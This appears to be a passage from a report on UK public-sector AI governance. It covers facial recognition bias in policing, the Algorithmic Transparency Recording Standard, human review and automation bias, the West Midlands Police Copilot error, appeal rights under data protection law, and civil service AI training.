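Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known about for over a year before the results came out. Police forces had successfully argued for reversing a measure that addressed it, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. DESIblitz, a news site, quotes the police lead for the database as saying the return to the original threshold was meant "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

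In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced the correct match rate by 1.6 percentage points and cut the false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%. That seems a good trade-off, though the loss of correct matches could be greater with blurred images. The Committee wanted providers to weigh this kind of choice, but the forces made it out of public view. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

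The Home Office responded by buying a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says the new algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police also reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says they found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found staff searching with blurred images and images containing several faces. The replacement will be available to forces from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), so forces will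 get it more than a year after the Home Office made the problem public.

### Live cameras in Essex

POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live facial recognition in March 2026. Two studies of the Corsight software used in Essex show why a provider should test a system on the street as well as on prepared data.

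The National Physical Laboratory tested the software on the dataset it had used for an earlier system. The software found 89% of the people on an 18,000-image watchlist and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At those rates, the illustrative crowd of 100,000 would produce about 17 false alerts and 9 true ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds the laboratory considered. The official summary doesn't give this result for the third threshold, which was the lowest.

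University of Cambridge researchers instead recruited nearly 200 people to test the cameras during a real deployment. The system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Computer Weekly reported that it was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. This is a different kind of bias from the one in the national database. Wanted Black people were more likely to be caught than wanted white people, but the finding does not show that innocent Black people set off more false alerts.

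Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the software had also matched Black men most often and white men least often in the laboratory test, though the difference was not statistically significant. This could mean that the groups fare equally, or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Essex Police paused its cameras after receiving the Cambridge study, updated the algorithm and resumed in April 2026. This is roughly what the Committee wanted a provider to do when monitoring finds a fault. A company then announced that 353,000 faces had been scanned without a false match. At the laboratory's rate, there would have been about 60 false matches, so the force may have used a shorter watchlist or a stricter setting, or counted errors differently.

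Essex Police (2026) also published an equality impact assessment, which lists the studies, audits and standards they relied on. One of the standards concerns modelling medical images for 3D printing, which has no obvious relevance to recognising faces in a street. The length of such a list is a poor guide to how well a force has tested for bias.

In November 2026 the government proposed making some of this compulsory for police. Police technologies would have to undergo independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals, so they do not bind forces yet. If enacted, they would bring policing closer to the compulsory assessment that the Committee wanted for every public service.

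### What other providers reported

The replies to the Committee's 2023 survey describe many procedures but hardly any results. On assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions had added fairness, human review and explainability to its data protection form, much as the Committee had suggested, while HMRC, the tax authority, used a handbook and a quality checklist. On bias, the Ministry of Defence said it would examine its training data and rebalance datasets with excessive bias, and the Ministry of Justice held panels to discuss the ethics and legality of new algorithms. Birmingham City Council said only that it would keep engaging with others in the sector.

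The answers on monitoring were less detailed. The Department for Transport described a metric for choosing the best-performing method and estimating its real-world performance, which is a test before use. The Crown Commercial Service said it defined and monitored performance measures. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that AI's unpredictability could make testing difficult. In its summary of the replies, the Committee on Standards in Public Life reported no error rates for any system.

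The Department for Work and Pensions told the Committee that its models underwent "rigorous testing and monitoring for bias and accuracy". One of them flags possible fraud in claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The department's own fairness analysis of February 2024 found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not yet analysed race, sex or religion. The department judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision. The analysis became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. The department had blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model wrongly flagged more often.

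## Public notices, human responsibility, appeals and training

Claimants could not have used the Department for Work and Pensions' unpublished fairness analysis to contest a fraud flag. The remaining advice from the Committee on Standards in Public Life would help people in that position. Most importantly, they need to know that a system played a part in the decision, since they can't dispute a score they don't know about. They also need to be able to find an official responsible for the decision and have a way to contest it.

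### What public bodies should publish

In recommendation 2, the Committee asked public bodies to publish, before deploying AI, a statement of how their use of it complies with the law. Legal experts had told the Committee that bodies often pieced together a justification for new technology from several laws, especially in policing. Some contributors were content to leave this to the courts. Others objected that judges should not have to make the rules for such important technology case by case, using laws that Parliament wrote without AI in mind.

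A statement would at least show people the claimed legal basis before the system affects them, though it would not prove the claim right. South Wales Police could have published one before its facial recognition trial and still breached the equality duty.

In Recommendation 8, the Committee asked government for guidelines on what else public bodies should disclose. It wanted the public to know a system's purpose, how the body uses it and how it affects people's lives. It thought the guidelines should set out which features call for disclosure, such as using personal data to make predictions, and where to publish the information. The Freedom of Information Act already requires public bodies to publish some information without waiting for a request, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told the Committee it was difficult to assess how well they complied. People working on public-sector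 AI also said that sensational press coverage made their organisations wary of openness.

The Law Society had proposed a national register of algorithms in criminal justice, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was interested in running one. The Committee wrote that such a register could extend to other services if it had a sensible threshold, but a few paragraphs later it argued against a central database. It feared overwhelming paperwork, and contributors had complained that similar registers of government contracts were incomplete and hard to search. It also expected people to look on the website of the body they were dealing with.

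There is an argument for publishing notices both on each council's website and in a single list, because a claimant would probably look on the website, while a journalist comparing 50 councils needs the list.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The government built the central list anyway. In November 2021 it published the first version of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which it later presented to the Committee as its answer to recommendation 8. Teams fill in a template, and the completed records go into a repository on GOV.UK. *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that records must include details of decision-making, human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments. The Committee on Standards in Public Life reported that the records also cover legal requirements, which partly answers recommendation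 2.

In February 2024 the UK government announced that all departments would have to use its standard for recording algorithmic tools, and that December it published the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). A tool needs a record if it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. The requirement also covers arm's-length bodies, public organisations that work at some distance from ministers, if they deliver public services or deal directly with the public. Teams may withhold sensitive information, and the exemptions take account of suppliers' commercial interests.

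The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is only recommended for the wider public sector, so councils, police forces and most other local services do not have to follow it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a council website as an example of a tool that could meet the criteria, but the council would not have to publish anything about it.

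The gap is most serious in policing, where the Committee had found the lack of transparency "particularly pressing". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request lists only two police records. One is for DARAT, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse in Hampshire and Thames Valley, and the other for West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. Neither covers facial recognition, the police technology that has caused the most public argument.

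The standard is government policy, not law. In another written answer, *Government Departments*, Murray (2026) explains that teams requesting money for a tool within its scope must commit to publishing a record before they receive the funds. This gives the centre of government some leverage over new projects, but much less over a tool that needs no new budget, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already has. A commitment to publish is also weaker than the Committee's demand for a statement before deployment.

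### How many systems have a record

Departments were slow to publish records. Computer Weekly reported that the repository held seven records in March 2024, and that only eight of the 32 organisations that answered the question in a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reported 33 records in January 2025 and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. The committee was also "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector.

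Publication then sped up. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported a total of 59 records that May, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported 125 by April 2026. Ministers have not always given up-to-date figures. In November 2025, Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36".

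There is no reliable total to compare with the 125. Murray said in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across government. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified by March 2025 that fell within the standard's scope. It calls this "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That goes too far, because the exercise left out arm's-length bodies, tools that departments found or introduced after March 2025, and any they had missed. The records are still a large improvement on 2020, when even the government's own advisers had no such overview.

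The people a record concerns may not see it, even when it is published. Someone whose benefit payment stops has no particular reason to search a government repository for the name of a model. A sentence in the decision letter, with a link to the record, would be more useful. The Government Digital Service evaluated the effect of the records on public understanding and trust in March 2026, but its progress page does not give the results.

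### Who answers for a decision

Most experts who spoke to the Committee rejected giving AI legal personhood, under which a system could be liable for its own decisions as a company is. They wanted people to remain responsible. In recommendation 11, the Committee asked providers to allocate responsibility clearly, document it and make sure operators can exercise it.

The report suggests that senior leaders decide whether to introduce a system and set the rules for governing it. Project managers would oversee the whole process, assess how it affects different groups and make improvements. Operators would check the data going in, look for errors and accept or reject the system's recommendations. Leaders would be ultimately accountable, so if the software does not let caseworkers correct a bad recommendation, the leader who approved the software should answer for that.

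How closely officials should be involved depends on the decision. For a simple automated task, they may only need to monitor the results. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, an official can see how the system weighs factors and intervene. Some contributors disliked this model because it fits human judgement around the machine, and they preferred to plan the whole process as a partnership between the two. Others thought that when a decision could seriously harm someone, AI should only advise. A system might flag a possible melanoma, for instance, but a doctor would make the diagnosis. The Committee treated this last arrangement as full human responsibility and left senior leaders to choose among the models.

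Giving a human the final say would have made 69% of the Committee's survey respondents more comfortable, compared with 51% for an easy-to-understand explanation of the software's decision. These answers show what reassures people, but a final human judgement protects them only if the human notices when the system is wrong.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Experiments give good reason to doubt that people reliably catch an AI system's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from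 about 82% to 45%.

Radiologists are highly trained and had the image in front of them. A benefits officer looking at a risk score may have less to check it against. But people may not defer to software any more than they do to colleagues. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert.

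In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, reviewers can learn to be careful, but a written instruction to check may not be enough.

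The Committee partly anticipated the problem. It wrote that responsibility is meaningless unless officials have "both the knowledge and the power to implement change". It also quoted ICO guidance that requires reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it. But the Committee did not ask providers to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. Providers could do so by slipping cases with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers correct. Without some such test, the fact that a member of staff makes the final decision is little evidence of how safe the process is.

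### Oversight and West Midlands Police

An operator who accepts or rejects an AI system's recommendations may not know how the choice of data affected them, so the Committee wanted senior leaders to oversee everything from data entry to the final decision. It considered this enough for low-risk uses, but favoured independent ethics committees in areas such as health and policing. In the text before recommendation 13, it said public bodies should act on these committees' advice. It doubted that campaign groups alone could keep up with AI across the whole of government.

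Most of the oversight that organisations described to the Committee in 2023 was internal. HMRC and the Department for Transport had boards for AI, and Birmingham City Council relied on its information assurance board. The Ministry of Defence had an ethics panel to advise one of its most senior officials. Government auditors found good practice in data ethics at the Ministry of Justice but recommended more work on AI strategy and risk management.

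In 2020 the Committee's model was West Midlands Police. The force had its own data laboratory, whose developers understood the ethical limits of police work. An ethics committee advised on the laboratory's projects and published its minutes in full, including its criticisms of the police. Superintendent Chris Todd told the Committee that the force used oversight bodies "to assure ourselves that we have consent from the public". However good its advice, an ethics committee cannot consent on the public's behalf.

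The force's most damaging AI error came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. In October 2025, after advice from the police, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, at first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that it had come from Copilot, and he retired within days. The police inspectorate also found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, so the ban can't be blamed on Copilot alone.

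Nearly every safeguard in this part of the Committee's advice failed in that case. Nobody told the supporters that AI had contributed to the evidence against them. The staff who handled the evidence missed an error that they could have found by checking a fixture list, and the chief constable did not know where the error had come from. An ethics committee that reviews proposals from a data laboratory is also unlikely to stop this sort of mistake, because employees can use an AI assistant without submitting a proposal. The Committee's advice assumes that an organisation decides to introduce a system for a particular purpose, but general-purpose assistants need rules about what staff may use them for and how they must check the answers.

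### Appeals and data protection law

In Recommendation 14, the Committee said that providers must always tell citizens that they have a right to appeal against automated and AI-assisted decisions, and how to do so. It did not want a separate appeals system for AI. People can already use complaints procedures, ombudsmen, internal reviews and tribunals, and if those fail they may be able to ask a court for judicial review. A public body has to justify its decision in these forums whether or not it used AI. It should therefore be able to trace how it designed, bought and used an AI system, since a failure at any of those stages could lead to a bad decision.

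The amount of explanation needed depends on what is at stake. The Committee heard that a person refused a service needs reasons specific to their case, while a general description may be enough for a minor administrative decision. Officials can have good grounds for withholding some details, for example if companies could use them to evade an inspection. The Committee put the burden of proof on the official who wants to withhold them.

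Data protection law gives stronger rights but covers fewer decisions. In 2020, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricted "solely" automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Some legal experts told the Committee that an official could avoid the restriction by glancing at each result before approving it. The Committee was satisfied that ICO guidance had dealt with this by requiring human involvement to be meaningful.

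The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put that test into legislation. It replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When organisations judge this, they must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

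The Act also relaxed the rules by letting organisations make significant automated decisions on any ordinary lawful basis except the new one for "recognised legitimate interests". Tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about any significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

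Suppose a council's software scores a benefit claim as high risk and the council stops the payment. The claimant has all four of these safeguards if nobody meaningfully reviewed the score, but none of them if an officer did. She can still appeal against the decision in the usual way and request a copy of her personal data, but she may not realise that there was a score. Recommendation 14 would cover her in both cases, so it is most valuable when an officer has reviewed the score and the law protects her least. The evidence on human reviewers strengthens the argument for it, because a conscientious officer may still be swayed by a wrong score.

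Public bodies do not seem to have grasped the difference. In 2023 the Committee asked them how people could challenge automated and AI-assisted decisions through independent and transparent procedures. In its summary, the Department for Work and Pensions answered that AI did not replace human judgement in determining or denying payments. HMRC said it always kept a human in the loop for compliance cases, and the Ministry of Defence cited its principle of "Human Centricity". The Department for Transport came a little closer to answering the question by pointing to data protection law and the privacy information it provides, but none of the four said where a citizen could send an appeal.

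Ministers have also struggled to say how public bodies can explain AI-driven decisions to citizens if the models are proprietary. When an MP asked, Murray cited the ATRS and suppliers' obligation to provide enough information for the records. But a record describes a tool in general, so a claimant cannot learn from it why the tool flagged her. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has included public-sector automated decision-making in its latest programme of work, so the rules may change again.

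### Training

The Committee's last recommendation, on training, supports all the others. Commissioners need the technical knowledge to judge whether a system is explainable enough for the decisions it will inform. Senior leaders need to know, for example, that AI can amplify past discrimination in their policy area. Operators need to understand the system they use well enough to enter data correctly, spot errors and decide when to depart from its advice. The Committee thought it unreasonable to hold operators accountable for accepting or rejecting an AI decision if nobody had trained them properly.

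The report recommended that training start before deployment and continue while the system is in use, because suppliers keep upgrading their products. This has become more important with language models, whose abilities and typical mistakes can change a lot between versions. An officer who has learned to watch for one kind of error may miss a different kind in a newer model.

In 2023 much of the training that organisations described to the Committee was still being planned. The Ministry of Defence was developing a skills framework, the Department for Work and Pensions was planning a data literacy programme that would include AI ethics, and the Department for Transport expected to introduce its plan by 2024. Birmingham City Council said it expected staff to have AI training, as they would for any new system.

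The government has since become more ambitious about training. In June 2025 it promised AI training for every civil servant (Think Digital Partners, *All civil servants to get AI training*, 2025). It has also planned programmes to turn civil service technologists into AI engineers (Civil Service World, *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*). The Open Innovation Team's *AI Adoption Unit* offers coaching in generative AI, and warns that civil servants who experiment without support often get patchy results and create security risks.

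General courses like these are useful, but they are not quite what the Committee asked for. A course on writing better prompts will not teach a caseworker when a fraud model tends to be wrong. The Central Digital and Data Office's *GDS's user research on AI in government* (2025) reports that teams running live AI services said they needed regular updates on guidance and good practice for building, testing and monitoring them. Leaders may need particular attention, because they approve these systems but may have the least experience of using them. Think Digital Partners cites government estimates that the most junior civil servants spend almost two-thirds of their time on routine tasks that AI could automate, while the most senior spend none.

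Specialists are also scarce. In the National Audit Office's survey for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published in March 2024, 70% of government bodies said skills were a barrier to adopting AI. About half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, which the Public Accounts Committee blamed partly on uncompetitive pay. The committee doubted that the government's planned reforms would succeed where earlier ones had failed.

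DSIT marked the committee's recommendation on skills as complete in May 2026, Beyond the Vote reported, but the recommendation only asked for a letter explaining how the reforms would close the gap and how the government would monitor them. DSIT moved its deadline for getting more digital expertise onto departmental boards from June to December 2026.
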